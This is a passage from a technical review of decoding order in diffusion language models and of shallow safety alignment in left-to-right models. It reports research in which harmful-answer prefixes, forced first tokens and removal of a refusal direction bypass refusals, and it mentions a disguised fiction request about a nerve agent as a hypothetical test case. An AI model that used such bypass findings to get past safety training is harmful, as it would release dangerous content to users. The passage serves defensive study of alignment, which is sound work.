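If the sampler draws the opening and the body at the same time, neither draw can depend on the other. It then pairs "refuse" with a harmful body 0.35 × 0.40 = 14% of the time, although the model gives that pair a probability of zero. Overall, 40% of bodies are still harmful, because each part has the right probability by itself. In a longer answer, however, the model would have to continue from a pair that should never have occurred.

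Asadov and colleagues illustrate the problem with two blanks that should read either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. Drawing both at once gives "New Angeles" or "Los York" half of the time. They measure the lost information by the total correlation of the tokens:

C = (sum of the entropies of the single tokens) − (entropy of all the tokens together)

C is zero if the tokens are independent. It is 1 bit for the two cities and about 0.35 bits for the opening and body. For four adjacent tokens in LLaDA, the average estimate was about 5 bits when all later text was blank and about 1.7 bits with text on both sides. Fixing several tokens together therefore loses the most information when little of the surrounding text exists. The LLaDA estimates come from Wikipedia articles and Python code, not from answers to requests. Asadov and colleagues also chose which blocks of tokens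 to measure, whereas a normal sampler would have picked positions with more certain predictions.

Picking positions where the model is confident helps because C can't exceed the sum of the individual entropies minus the largest of them. If at most one of the tokens is uncertain, C is zero. But a confidence rule scores each position separately, so it can't distinguish two independent coin tosses from two blanks that must match.

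Smaller steps also help. *ParallelBench* (2025) proves that choosing a group of tokens in two successive steps instead of one never increases the total dependency lost, and choosing one token at a time reduces it to zero.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, isolated this kind of error in an artificial language whose probabilities they knew exactly. Each block had seven content bits and an eighth bit set by whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. When the sampler drew all eight bits at once, about half of the blocks broke this rule, even though the probability for each individual bit was correct.

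The same work shows that a sampler could repair such errors exactly by rejecting bad draws, but it would need at least 2^C attempts on average, with C in bits. For a typical block of four tokens at 5 bits, that is at least 32 attempts, so fixing the four tokens one by one would be quicker.

Easy-first order can make parallel errors worse. *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering* (Cai and Li, 2026) studies a sampler with exact probabilities that adds tokens to each step until their summed entropy passes a limit. Cai and Li prove that if the sampler takes positions in random order, it can reach any desired accuracy in a number of steps that grows with the text's entropy and only weakly with its length. If it takes the lowest-entropy positions first, they prove that the error is large for some distributions. One likely reason is that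 closely related tokens tend to have similar entropies, so sorting can put them in the same step, whereas a random order usually separates them. The proof of large error uses specially constructed distributions, and Cai and Li note that the sorted version has worked well in practice.

### When the model's probabilities are wrong

Even when a sampler fixes one token at a time, order affects its output if the model's predictions are imperfect. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) attributes the order sensitivity of diffusion models to these imperfections. Yao measured the effect by having LLaDA-2.1-mini score the same 1,000 web texts in several orders. With exact probabilities, the chain rule would give a text the same score in every order. The average natural-log probability per token was −3.00 in left-to-right order and −3.49 in the worst order. The worst order was a diagnostic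 that used the known text to reveal the least expected token first, so orders that a real sampler could follow differed by less than this.

The size of the effect depends on the task. On ordinary text, Kim and colleagues found that the loss per token rose only from 3.171 in left-to-right order to 3.245 in random order. On Sudoku, where some cells are far easier to fill than others, their model solved 6.88% of the puzzles in random order, 18.51% with the confidence rule and 89.49% with the margin rule. Random order can also lower scores on questions in ordinary language. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Yao found that greedy decoding with LLaDA-2.1-mini scored 54.78% from left to right, 53.12% with the confidence rule and 19.62% in random order.

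### Why early uncertainty may cost more

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for deciding easy things first when the model is imperfect. They compare the model's texts with the distribution that it was trained to match by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(model ‖ data) = average of log [ P_model(text) / P_data(text) ], over texts that the model generates

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model fixes *T* tokens one at a time by sampling. By the chain rule, both probabilities are products of *T* factors, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of *T* terms:

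KL(model ‖ data) = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

Here e_t is the average divergence between the model's prediction at step *t* and the correct prediction in the same context. The average covers the contexts that the model itself creates, including any that contain its earlier mistakes. This equation is proved. The order of decisions matters in the equation because it determines which predictions the model has to make and in which contexts.

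Nobody can calculate these errors for a real model, since the correct predictions are unknown. The next step is therefore an assumption:

e_t ≤ αH_t + λ(e₁ + … + e_{t−1}) + b

H_t is the entropy of the token fixed at step *t*. The constant α describes how much the error grows with uncertainty, λ how much earlier errors add to later ones, and *b* covers whatever remains. Let S_t be the total error after *t* steps. Adding e_t to the previous total gives

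S_t ≤ (1 + λ)S_{t−1} + αH_t + b

Each remaining step thus multiplies the contribution of H_t by 1 + λ, and after the last step

KL(model ‖ data) ≤ Σ α(1 + λ)^(T−t) H_t + a constant that does not depend on the order

The published derivation wrongly equates a geometric series with the power (1 + λ)^(T−t), but the weights still follow from the inequality for S_t.

With λ = 0.1 and *T* = 100, the first weight is 1.1⁹⁹, or about 12,500, times the last, so the same amount of uncertainty adds far more to the bound at the first step than at the last. With λ = 0, all the weights are equal, and the bound depends only on the sum of the entropies. By the chain rule, that sum is the same in every order if the model's contexts resemble the data, so the order doesn't affect the bound. Easy-first order can't reduce a text's total uncertainty, but it can move uncertainty to later steps, which is an advantage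 if errors propagate.

The size of that advantage is unclear. Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring the errors of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters against one with 7 billion, which they treated as the truth. Errors grew with entropy, but the fitted formula explained only about a quarter of their variation (*R*² = 0.26). The test also used the average of the earlier errors, whereas the bound uses their sum. If the average is the right quantity, the first weight is only about 1.7 times the last with the same λ of 0.1. The parsing experiment by Lê and Fokkens also suggests that errors propagate, but only to a limited extent.

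Zhang and colleagues also do not prove that the easy-first rule, which takes the lowest-entropy position at each step, gives the lowest bound. Making a slightly harder decision early can give a lower bound if it settles other decisions. Suppose that one token has an entropy of 0.5 and is independent of the rest, while two others have an entropy of 0.6 each and always match. The easy-first rule starts with the independent token, so the entropies at the three steps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0. With λ = 0.1, the weighted sum is 1.265α. Starting with one of the matching tokens gives entropies of 0.6, 0 and 0.5, and a lower sum of 1.226α.

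Easy-first order still does better in experiments on tasks where some decisions clearly depend on others. In written addition, the last digit is the easiest, because each digit to its left may depend on a carry. Zhang and colleagues trained small autoregressive models to add ten-digit numbers and found that working from right to left helped most when the model was weak, while a nearly perfect model did about equally well in both directions. LLaDA got 89% to 99% of similar sums right with the confidence rule, depending on the setting, and 69% to 84% from left to right.

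*Where-to-Unmask* (2026) provides evidence that early steps matter more. The experiment started with an order computed from the correct answers, then switched to a random or margin-based order for one tenth of the steps at a time. Switching during early steps lowered accuracy on most tasks, while switching during late steps did less damage. Using the answer-based order for only the first half of the steps kept most of its benefit. This is consistent with weights that decline over time, but it doesn't show how steeply.

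### Accuracy and safety

None of these experiments measured harm, and the bound concerns how closely the model matches its training distribution. If that distribution pairs every dangerous request with a refusal, a closer match should on average make answers safer, which is a reason to expect some benefit from easy-first order in aligned models. A closer match could just as well lead a base model trained on ordinary web text to reproduce harmful material more faithfully.

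In the two-part example with λ = 0.1, the bound is 1.145α if the opening is decided first and 1.148α if the body is. Deciding the opening first therefore gives a slightly lower bound, but greedy decoding in that order always produces the harmful answer. These results are consistent because the bound applies to sampling, which gives 40% harm in both orders when the probabilities are exact. The bound does not apply to a diffusion model that ranks positions by confidence and then takes the top token.

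A small divergence is also a weak guarantee about rare events. Under Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, including a harmful answer, can differ between two distributions by up to √(KL/2), with KL in nats. An average error of only 0.0001 nats per token adds up to 0.02 over a 200-token answer, which would allow the rate of harmful answers to be ten percentage points higher than in the training distribution. By comparison, the attack success rate of the aligned LLaDA was 1.29%. Because the divergence counts errors on all tokens alike, an order could also lower the total by improving hundreds of harmless words while making the choice between "can" and "can't" less reliable.

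## Where confidence picks the wrong order

The theoretical case for easy-first order assumes that a model makes its largest errors where it is least certain. Kim and No (2026) show in *The Confidence Shortcut* that this assumption can fail. A model may be nearly certain of a token because it fits a familiar local pattern, even though the right token depends on something further away that the model has not yet worked out. The confidence rule ranks positions by certainty alone, so it commits to such a token early. Kim and No call this the confidence shortcut. They study it mainly in long addition, where simple arithmetic shows which digits depend on which.

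### A carry chain

Take the sum 53628 + 16374 = 70002:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to add | 5 + 1 | 3 + 6 | 6 + 3 | 2 + 7 | 8 + 4 |
| Total without carry | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit in the answer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A column whose digits add up to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. The three middle columns each add up to 9, so they form a chain that passes the carry from column 5 to column 1, which Kim and No call the head of the chain. If the first number ended in 1 instead of 8, the answer would be 69995, so the leading digit depends on a column four places away.

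A model can get nearly all ordinary sums right with a rule that uses only the next few columns to the right of each digit. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so three neighbouring columns all do so only once in a thousand. But the model can stay just as confident when a long chain of such columns puts the source of the carry out of range. Here it would add 5 and 1 and answer 6, missing the carry.

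Choosing the digits from right to left avoids the problem, because each correct digit shows whether to carry into the next column. Where two digits add up to 9, a 0 in the answer means a carry came in and passed to the left, and a 9 means there was no carry. The model then needs to look back only one column at each step.

The prompt contains all the digits from the start, but a model that fixes the head too early lacks the intermediate results that would break one long calculation into several short ones.

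### Tests on addition

Kim and No trained a masked diffusion model with 0.35 million parameters on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers, using the standard method of random blanks. They then compared the confidence rule with strict right-to-left commitment on new sums, both with a budget of one.

They also trained the same network with two methods that adapt the training to the confidence rule. PUMA trains the model on partial answers where the positions it was most confident about are already filled with the correct digits. PAPL keeps the random blanks but gives extra weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of sums with every digit correct, first for the confidence rule and then for right-to-left order.

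| Shortest chain in the test | Random blanks | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| 4 columns | 99.8 / 100.0 | 86.8 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 94.2 |
| 12 columns | 99.6 / 100.0 | 86.4 / 100.0 | 61.8 / 72.4 |
| 20 columns | 98.4 / 100.0 | 82.6 / 100.0 | 46.2 / 58.0 |
| 28 columns | 99.2 / 100.0 | 90.8 / 100.0 | 2.6 / 3.0 |

With random blanks, the confidence rule made the model get about four sums in 500 wrong on the longest chains. These errors were few, but the order alone caused them, since the same network solved every sum when working from the right. PUMA raised the error rate on those chains from 0.8% to 9.2%. The PUMA model could still do the arithmetic, since it made no errors when working right to left. The PAPL model mostly could not, and no reordering of its output would fix that. All three models solved at least 99.9% of ordinary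 sums, so a test without long chains would not have revealed these errors.

A larger network did not solve the problem. When Kim and No made the PUMA model about 26 times bigger, its score on the longest chains under the confidence rule fell to 73.0%.

Kim and No examined 2,281 sums whose chains ended before the leading digit of the answer. Whenever the random-blank or PUMA model failed, the digit at the head of the chain was wrong. The random-blank model had only 18 failures, and a median of 82% of the chain was still blank when it fixed that digit. The PUMA model had 332 failures, with a median of 100%. In 751 sums, the PUMA model fixed the head before any digit in the chain, and its digit always matched a guess from the head column alone. The digit was right in the 441 sums where that guess fit the true carry and wrong in the other 310.

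LLaDA-8B Base makes the same kind of mistake. With four worked examples in the prompt and no further training, it failed on 17 of 200 sums (8.5%) with 28-column chains under the confidence rule, and on none when it filled in the digits from right to left. Fifteen of the 17 failures included a wrong digit at the head. On average, the model gave those digits a probability of 0.96 and filled them in while 51% of the chain was still blank. A sampler that accepts only very probable tokens would have accepted many of them.

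Chain length can't be the whole explanation, because LLaDA failed on 13% of sums with 8-column chains but only 2.5% of those with 20-column chains. The confidence rule was also far better than random order, which solved only 48.5% of the sums with the longest chains.

LLaDA's activations do contain information about which digits are ready. Kim and No fitted a simple linear score to them that ranks positions by whether the neighbouring column already determines the carry. Choosing positions by this score raised LLaDA's result from 165 to 179 correct sums out of 180. But the method is not reliable, because it lowered the random-blank model's result from 175 to 167. Goldberg and Elhadad's parser similarly learned when an arc was ready.

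### Mazes, Sudoku and other puzzles

In a second task, the model had to mark each open cell of a maze as on or off the route from start to goal. Inside a long corridor, a cell on the route has the same surroundings as a cell in a blind alley. Kim and No's reference order follows the true dependencies. It begins at the dead ends, which can't be on the route, and works back from them until only the route remains. In mazes with a corridor of at least 60 cells on the route, this order raised the share of perfect solutions from 93.0% to 100% for the random-blank model, from 67.5% to 98.5% for PUMA and from 56.0% to 100% for PAPL. But when the minimum was 30 cells, the random-blank model did better under the confidence rule (98.8% against 95.0%).

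Sudoku is a counterexample. The confidence rule filled 62.9% of blank cells correctly, compared with about 58% for two orders taken from a solver program, and PUMA training raised its score to 75.3%. When only one digit can go in a cell, that makes the cell both easy to fill and ready to be filled. In nested arithmetic expressions, where each outer result depends on the inner ones, computing the inner results first gave no consistent gain. The confidence shortcut is therefore a risk in tasks where a local pattern usually but not always gives the right answer, rather than a general flaw of easy-first order.

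### Remasking and the wrong digits

If a model fixes a digit too early, the sampler could turn it back into a blank and fill it in again later. Kim and No tried this on the PUMA model, which solved about 90% of the sums with the longest chains. Three versions of ReMDM, a method that turns some fixed tokens back into blanks during generation, raised this to between 90.9% and 93.1%. PRISM, which learns to judge the quality of each token, raised it to 95.1%. The PAPL model solved at most 3.1% with any method.

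One likely reason is that the model assigns high probability to the wrong digits. A method that reopens the least confident tokens will tend to pass over a wrong digit with a probability of 0.96.

A much slower check raised the PUMA model's score to 99.9%. It blanked each digit of the finished answer in turn, measured how well that digit fitted the other 32, and replaced the one that fitted worst. Each round took 33 extra predictions. Because the whole chain was already in place, the check could use the neighbouring digits to find the error.

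The same check barely helped in the mazes, raising the PUMA model from 67.5% to 68.5%. Wrong cells there were clustered, with 96.8% of the open cells next to a wrong cell also wrong. When the check blanks one wrong cell, the wrong cells around it still support the mistake.

### How far the order really varies

Digits and maze cells can be filled in almost any order, but confidence rules stay much closer to left-to-right in ordinary prose. Yao measured how closely they follow that order in the first 32-token block of each answer, excluding end-of-text markers. The rank correlation with strict left-to-right order was 0.89 for the confidence rule and 0.81 for the margin rule, where 1 means an identical order.

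The blank next to the existing text is usually the easiest to predict. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that masked diffusion models use information best when it is close to the blank, and that Dream does better when the information is to the left of the blank. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) suggests that an unbroken stretch of text may also be easier for an imperfect model to continue than a text with scattered gaps. A preference for nearby evidence could also encourage shortcuts, because the model would then give more weight to local patterns than to distant facts.

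Confidence picks the wrong order mainly at the end of the answer. In one of Yao's examples, the model fixed three words from the left and then put an end-of-text token in the last position, with a confidence of only 0.50. This made end-of-text tokens more likely in the neighbouring positions, and the model filled seventeen of them from right to left before returning to the middle at step 22. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) traces this behaviour to training, in which end-of-text tokens fill the unused space after short answers and so become far too common. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a U-shaped path, in which the sampler starts at both ends and works inwards. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) points out that an early end-of-text token fixes the length of the text too soon.

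Yao's model completes its 32-token blocks from left to right, so its order could not stray far from left to right overall. In *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026) let samplers choose among 128 or 256 positions at once. The samplers then fixed about half of the tokens in the Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion models, and about three quarters in LLaDA, while a position to their left was still blank.

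This freedom lowered LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 256-token window and one of the two prompts tested, the model solved 35.5% of them. When the sampler could place an end marker only at the leftmost blank, the score rose to 57.4%. When it could only fill blanks from left to right, the score was 82.3%. Filling in one token per step instead of several made almost no difference, so the loss came from the order, not from parallel sampling.

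These samplers use a threshold of 0.9, and if no token reaches it, they fix the most probable one, wherever it is in the sequence. These forced choices made up 11% to 35% of all commitments but started 61% to 72% of the failures that left-to-right order avoided. Even at equal confidence, a token fixed with a gap to its left was more likely to change whether the final answer was correct, roughly 8 to 15 times as likely in three of the models but less than twice in LLaDA. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the leftmost position because Makarov and colleagues used left-to-right answers as their reference.

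The tokens fixed too early can include the final answer. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA 512 token positions for each competition problem in MATH-500. In 73.9% of its responses, LLaDA fixed the final answer before most of the reasoning that appears above it. To test whether this lowers accuracy, they turned GSM8K into a four-option quiz with a reserved slot for the answer, and kept the slot blank until about halfway through generation. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher in LLaDA and 13.9 points higher in Dream than when they held back one token of the reasoning for the same time.

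Yeom and colleagues also found that when they asked for the answer alone, the response was only seven tokens long and all their policies produced identical text. This limit is relevant to refusals because a bare refusal is about as short.

In safety experiments, the size of the window matters as much as which rule is used. With 32-token blocks, the confidence rule will probably fix the opening words early, much as left-to-right generation does. With a window of several hundred tokens, it may fix the length of the answer before any of the words. Refusals are usually shorter than detailed instructions, so placing the end marker early might make a refusal more likely, but none of these experiments tested that.

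### Predictions for safety

The parsing work, the theory and these puzzles suggest four predictions about harmful answers. All four are inferences, because none of the experiments behind them measured harm.

| Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Early errors matter more than late ones | Replacing a late token changes the attack success rate as much as replacing one of the first |
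| Correcting the first error removes later ones | The answer stays just as harmful after the correction |
| Order matters more when the model's errors are larger and its sampling is greedier | Reordering changes the answers of an accurate model, or of one that samples at random, just as much |
| Confidence ordering fails on requests that look harmless | The confidence rule compares as well with other orders on disguised requests as on open ones |

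The prediction about early errors follows from the weighted bound, if errors do propagate. Kim and No's tests on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining four others, also support it. The PUMA model solved only 31.7% of these puzzles from scratch but 99.2% when given half of a correct solution, so its weakness was in making the first choices. However, *Where-to-Unmask* found one case, LLaDA solving Sudoku with the margin rule, in which a worse order in the early steps did little harm. "Early" here refers to the step, not the position. Only tests on a model that can fix its tokens out of order can show which of the two matters.

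The evidence on correcting the first error is mixed. In Lê and Fokkens's parser, 27% of wrong decisions disappeared once earlier ones were right. Makarov and colleagues took failed answers and changed only the step where each first departed from the left-to-right version. This repaired 7 to 39 percentage points more of the answers than changing a similar earlier step did, but they tested only two models this way.

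A late correction may achieve much less. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) asked Dream, LLaDA and a related model, iLLaDA, multiple-choice questions and supplied the decisive evidence only at step 20 of 32. Accuracy was 55.6% when they then reopened only the answer, because the remaining reasoning often led the model back to its old choice, and 96.7% when they reopened both the answer and the reasoning. By analogy, changing "Sure" to "Sorry" should help most before the model has written any text around it.

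The prediction about greedy decoding is the least secure. In the two-part example, order mattered for greedy decoding but not for sampling one token at a time. Real models have errors, though, and random sampling can expose them. Yao compared four orders by perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text. The gap between the best and worst orders was 4.2 with greedy decoding and 495 with sampling at the model's normal temperature. Perplexity measures fluency, however, and the choice between refusing and complying may behave differently. The part about model error is also uncertain, because a bigger model is not always less sensitive to order, as the enlarged PUMA network showed.

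The prediction about harmless-looking requests follows from the confidence shortcut. Suppose someone asks for a novel scene in which a chemist explains each step of making a nerve agent. Most requests for fiction are harmless, so a model could be very confident in a willing opening, even though the scene's content makes the answer dangerous. The mistakes at the head of a carry chain went in both directions, and the same should be true here. For example, the word "kill" in "How do I kill a Python process?" might draw a confident refusal. A fair test would therefore count needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

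The analogy with parsing is weakest where it treats harm as a collection of errors. A parser makes many local decisions and can get one wrong but most of the others right, whereas refusal is close to a single global choice. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* gives an example with ten answers that share no tokens, so the first token fixed determines all the rest. If refusals and harmful answers also shared no tokens, the first commitment would matter even more than in parsing, but easy-first order would lose its main advantage, because any easy token would already determine whether the model refuses. Real answers lie somewhere in between, since refusals and harmful answers share some tokens, such as commas and full stops, which a sampler can fix without choosing between the two.

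Addition also has a known correct order, and its intermediate results are harmless digits. Nobody has shown what the equivalent order would be for a dangerous request. The text that would make the danger clear may be the instructions the model should not write.

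## First tokens and refusal in left-to-right models

A left-to-right model commits to the first token of its answer before any other. If early commitments matter most, the first few words should largely determine whether the answer is harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, and called the result shallow alignment.

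### Measuring shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Both models are now old: Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Gemma in early 2024. For each of 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI, another model wrote a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues gave both versions the same instruction and the same opening part of that answer, and compared their predictions by the same KL divergence as before, now for one token at a time:

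D_k = Σ P_aligned(v) × log [ P_aligned(v) / P_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token *v* that could appear at position *k*, and both probabilities depend on the instruction and the *k* − 1 tokens before it. Suppose only two tokens were possible. If the aligned model gave one a probability of 0.95 and the base model gave it 0.05, the divergence would be 2.65 nats. If the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.55, it would be 0.005 nats.

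The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Since the text in this test is harmful from the start, low divergence at later tokens means the aligned model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would. A deeply aligned model would instead give high probability to words that break off the answer.

A second experiment did the opposite. Qi and colleagues fixed a few words of refusal at the start of the base models' answers and let the models write the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4, as the judge, rated harmful.

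| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without a fixed opening, the aligned versions had harmfulness rates of 0% and 2.1%. A short opening phrase therefore made the base models look about as safe as the aligned ones, although nobody had trained them to refuse. They had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom then do what was asked. The length of the phrase also mattered, since "I apologize" alone left about one answer in seven harmful.

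Aligned models were just as sensitive to the opening of a harmful answer. When they had to continue from such an opening, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

### Why training changes the first tokens most

Refusals in training data mostly begin with stock phrases, and models learn to reproduce them. On HEx-PHI, the aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues point out that people hardly ever write examples that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model writes itself, does not make up for the lack of such examples. Once a model opens nearly every answer to a dangerous request with a refusal, it gets almost no feedback on how to continue from a harmful opening.

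Data that ranks one answer above another has a similar bias. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut off the answers in such datasets at various points and trained models on what was left. They found that the signal separating preferred from rejected answers was often in the early tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on complete refusals still mostly changes how the model begins its response. The training loss for a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, and training pushes up that token's raw score with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. A base model rarely starts with "I cannot", so the push is strong there. After those words, the model already gives a high probability to the tokens that continue the refusal, so training changes little.

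Their theorem assumes that the base model gives every later token a probability near 1. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, training's pull on a token is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why early tokens change more but not why later ones should hardly change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive training signals from many positions.

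Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises

λ × (expected harm) + KL(model ‖ base)

where λ sets how much harm counts against drift. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer after its first *t* tokens, if the model completes it in its usual way. Young defines the harm information of position *t* as the average squared change in this value:

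I_t = average of (h_t − h_{t−1})²

The terms I_t add up to the total variance of harm across the model's answers. If the first *k* tokens completely determine whether an answer is harmful, I_t is zero at every later position. Young calls the smallest such *k* the harm horizon and proves that the harm term provides no training signal beyond it. There, only the penalty acts, holding the model to its original behaviour.

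In the earlier two-part example, 40% of answers were harmful. Opening with a refusal lowers the expected harm from 0.40 to 0, and opening with compliance raises it to 0.62. The harm information is 0.086 for the opening and 0.154 for the body, so the opening accounts for only 36% of the variance. If compliance always led to harm, the opening would account for all of it, and training would have no signal for changing the body.

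Young's conclusion that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well it is carried out, is too strong for real models. The proof that later tokens receive no training signal requires early tokens to fully determine whether the output is harmful. The analysis of where the trained model ends up assumes a small λ and treats each position as if it had its own parameters. Real networks use the same weights at every position, so a change aimed at the first token can also affect later ones. Even so, the analysis predicts that a model will learn to recover from bad openings only if its training data includes them.

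### Critical windows

Researchers can estimate h_t for a real model by keeping the first *t* tokens of an answer, letting the model finish it many times, and counting the harmful results. Li, Karan and Chen (2025) built a general theory around this kind of experiment in *Blink of an eye*. They define a critical window as a few steps of generation during which a feature of the finished output appears.

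The theory treats a model's answers as a mixture of groups, such as safe and harmful ones. Suppose the end of a harmful answer is deleted and the model writes a new ending. If the deleted part is short, the new answer will almost certainly be harmful too. If the whole answer is deleted, the new one will be harmful only as often as the model's answers in general. The critical window is the transition between these two results.

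Li and colleagues locate the window by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a small number ε, there are two conditions:

- Before the window, the openings of harmful answers look like the openings of all answers: TV ≤ ε.
- After the window, the openings of harmful and safe answers hardly overlap: TV ≥ 1 − ε².

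Their theorem covers any group of answers and any larger group that contains it. Suppose that, at some cut, openings from the small group look like those from the large group, but the large group is still distinct from everything outside it. Regenerating an answer from the small group then gives nearly the distribution of the large one:

TV(regenerated answers, large group) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

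Here W is the probability of answers outside the large group divided by the probability of those inside it. The proof holds for distributions of any shape. It requires only that each cut removes information from the one before, which is true of both left-to-right and diffusion models.

The guarantee is weak when harm is rare. For a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, W is 99 for the harmful group, and even ε = 0.01 allows a distance of 0.71. The theory also does not prove that refusals have an early window. Li and colleagues derive the window in their safety example by assuming that safe and harmful answers become almost entirely distinct within a few tokens. That assumption fails in the two-part example, where regenerating a harmful answer from its opening gives a harmful result 62% of the time, so the outcome is not settled until the body is fixed.

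Narrow windows do not depend on left-to-right order. Li and colleagues also consider a masked diffusion process with two answers that differ at *d* positions. If a random fraction *m* of positions is still blank, the chance that no visible token distinguishes the answers is *m*^*d*. With 20 differing positions and 80% of the text blank, that chance is about 1%. Two very different answers should therefore become distinguishable early, but experiments are needed to test whether this happens within the first denoising steps for real refusals.

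Li and colleagues tested the theory on reasoning, not on refusals. They cut off answers to problems from the MATH benchmark at successive points and had the model complete each truncated answer 100 times. Moving the cut by one step raised the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 50 percentage points in 42.2% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% of those from Qwen-2.5-7B. Sudden commitments were common, but most answers did not have one this sharp.

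### A single trigger token

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the opening of a refusal to one token. They collected 72 refusals from each of several models, two for each of 36 harmful requests. The first token was "I" in 87.5% of refusals from Llama-2-7B and in every refusal from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The stock opening therefore still appears in much newer models than those Qi and colleagues studied.

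These figures show how refusals begin, but not how often an answer that begins with "I" is a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined both, using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, most refusals began with "I", but almost no compliant answers did. Compliant answers usually began with "The" or "To".

Gu and colleagues then set the first token of every answer by drawing it from the model's own refusal statistics, whether or not the request was harmful. The model generated the rest of the answer. They tested this method against eight attacks and used XSTest to measure over-refusal.

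| Model | Attack success, normal (%) | Attack success, token fixed (%) | Harmless prompts refused, normal (%) | Harmless prompts refused, token fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 11.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.8 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Success here means the answer contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. This is a crude measure that could miss harmful text after a polite refusal, but two people checked 50 of the supposedly safe answers from each model and found no such case. The method also made Gemma-2-9B refuse 20.8% of the harmless prompts, up from 12.0%, and lowered Qwen2.5's score on a programming test from 72.0% to 63.4%.

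### Cause or sign

The first token may cause a refusal, or it may be the first visible sign of a decision the network made while processing the request. Statistics on how responses begin are consistent with both explanations. Experiments can distinguish them by changing the first token while keeping the request the same, or by changing the network's internal activations before it generates any of the answer.

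Experiments that change a reply's opening tokens show that they causally affect whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues used a few fixed words to make base models refuse, though these models had not been trained to do so. Gu and colleagues also compared the trigger token with "Hi", which can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer. One attack on Vicuna succeeded 88% of the time normally, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with the trigger token. On Llama 2, the rates were 18%, 18% and 0%. Displacing the usual first word therefore accounts for about half of the drop in Vicuna and none of it in Llama 2. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to state an explicit decision before it replies, and overwriting that decision could make the reply safer or less safe.

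But Qwen2.5 answered 96% of the harmless prompts after a trigger token, so the effect of "I" depends on the request that precedes it. A model can also refuse after a compliant opening. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Llama 2 first offered to help and then refused. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) locates the start of a refusal by its first declining clause, because a model may agree to help with writing in general before it declines to write fake reviews.

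Experiments on activations show that refusal also depends on the model's internal state. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a pattern of activation, called a direction, that controls refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The 2024 experiment doesn't show when the decision to refuse forms, because it removed the direction at every position, including those in the answer.

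*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) gives better evidence on timing. It copied activations from one run of a model into another at chosen positions inside the request, a method called patching. Patching around the point where the harmful idea appears produced refusal rates above 60% at best, compared with about 30% at the last token of the request. When the patch covered six tokens, the last position did slightly better. The decision therefore begins to form in the middle of the request, before the model has written anything.

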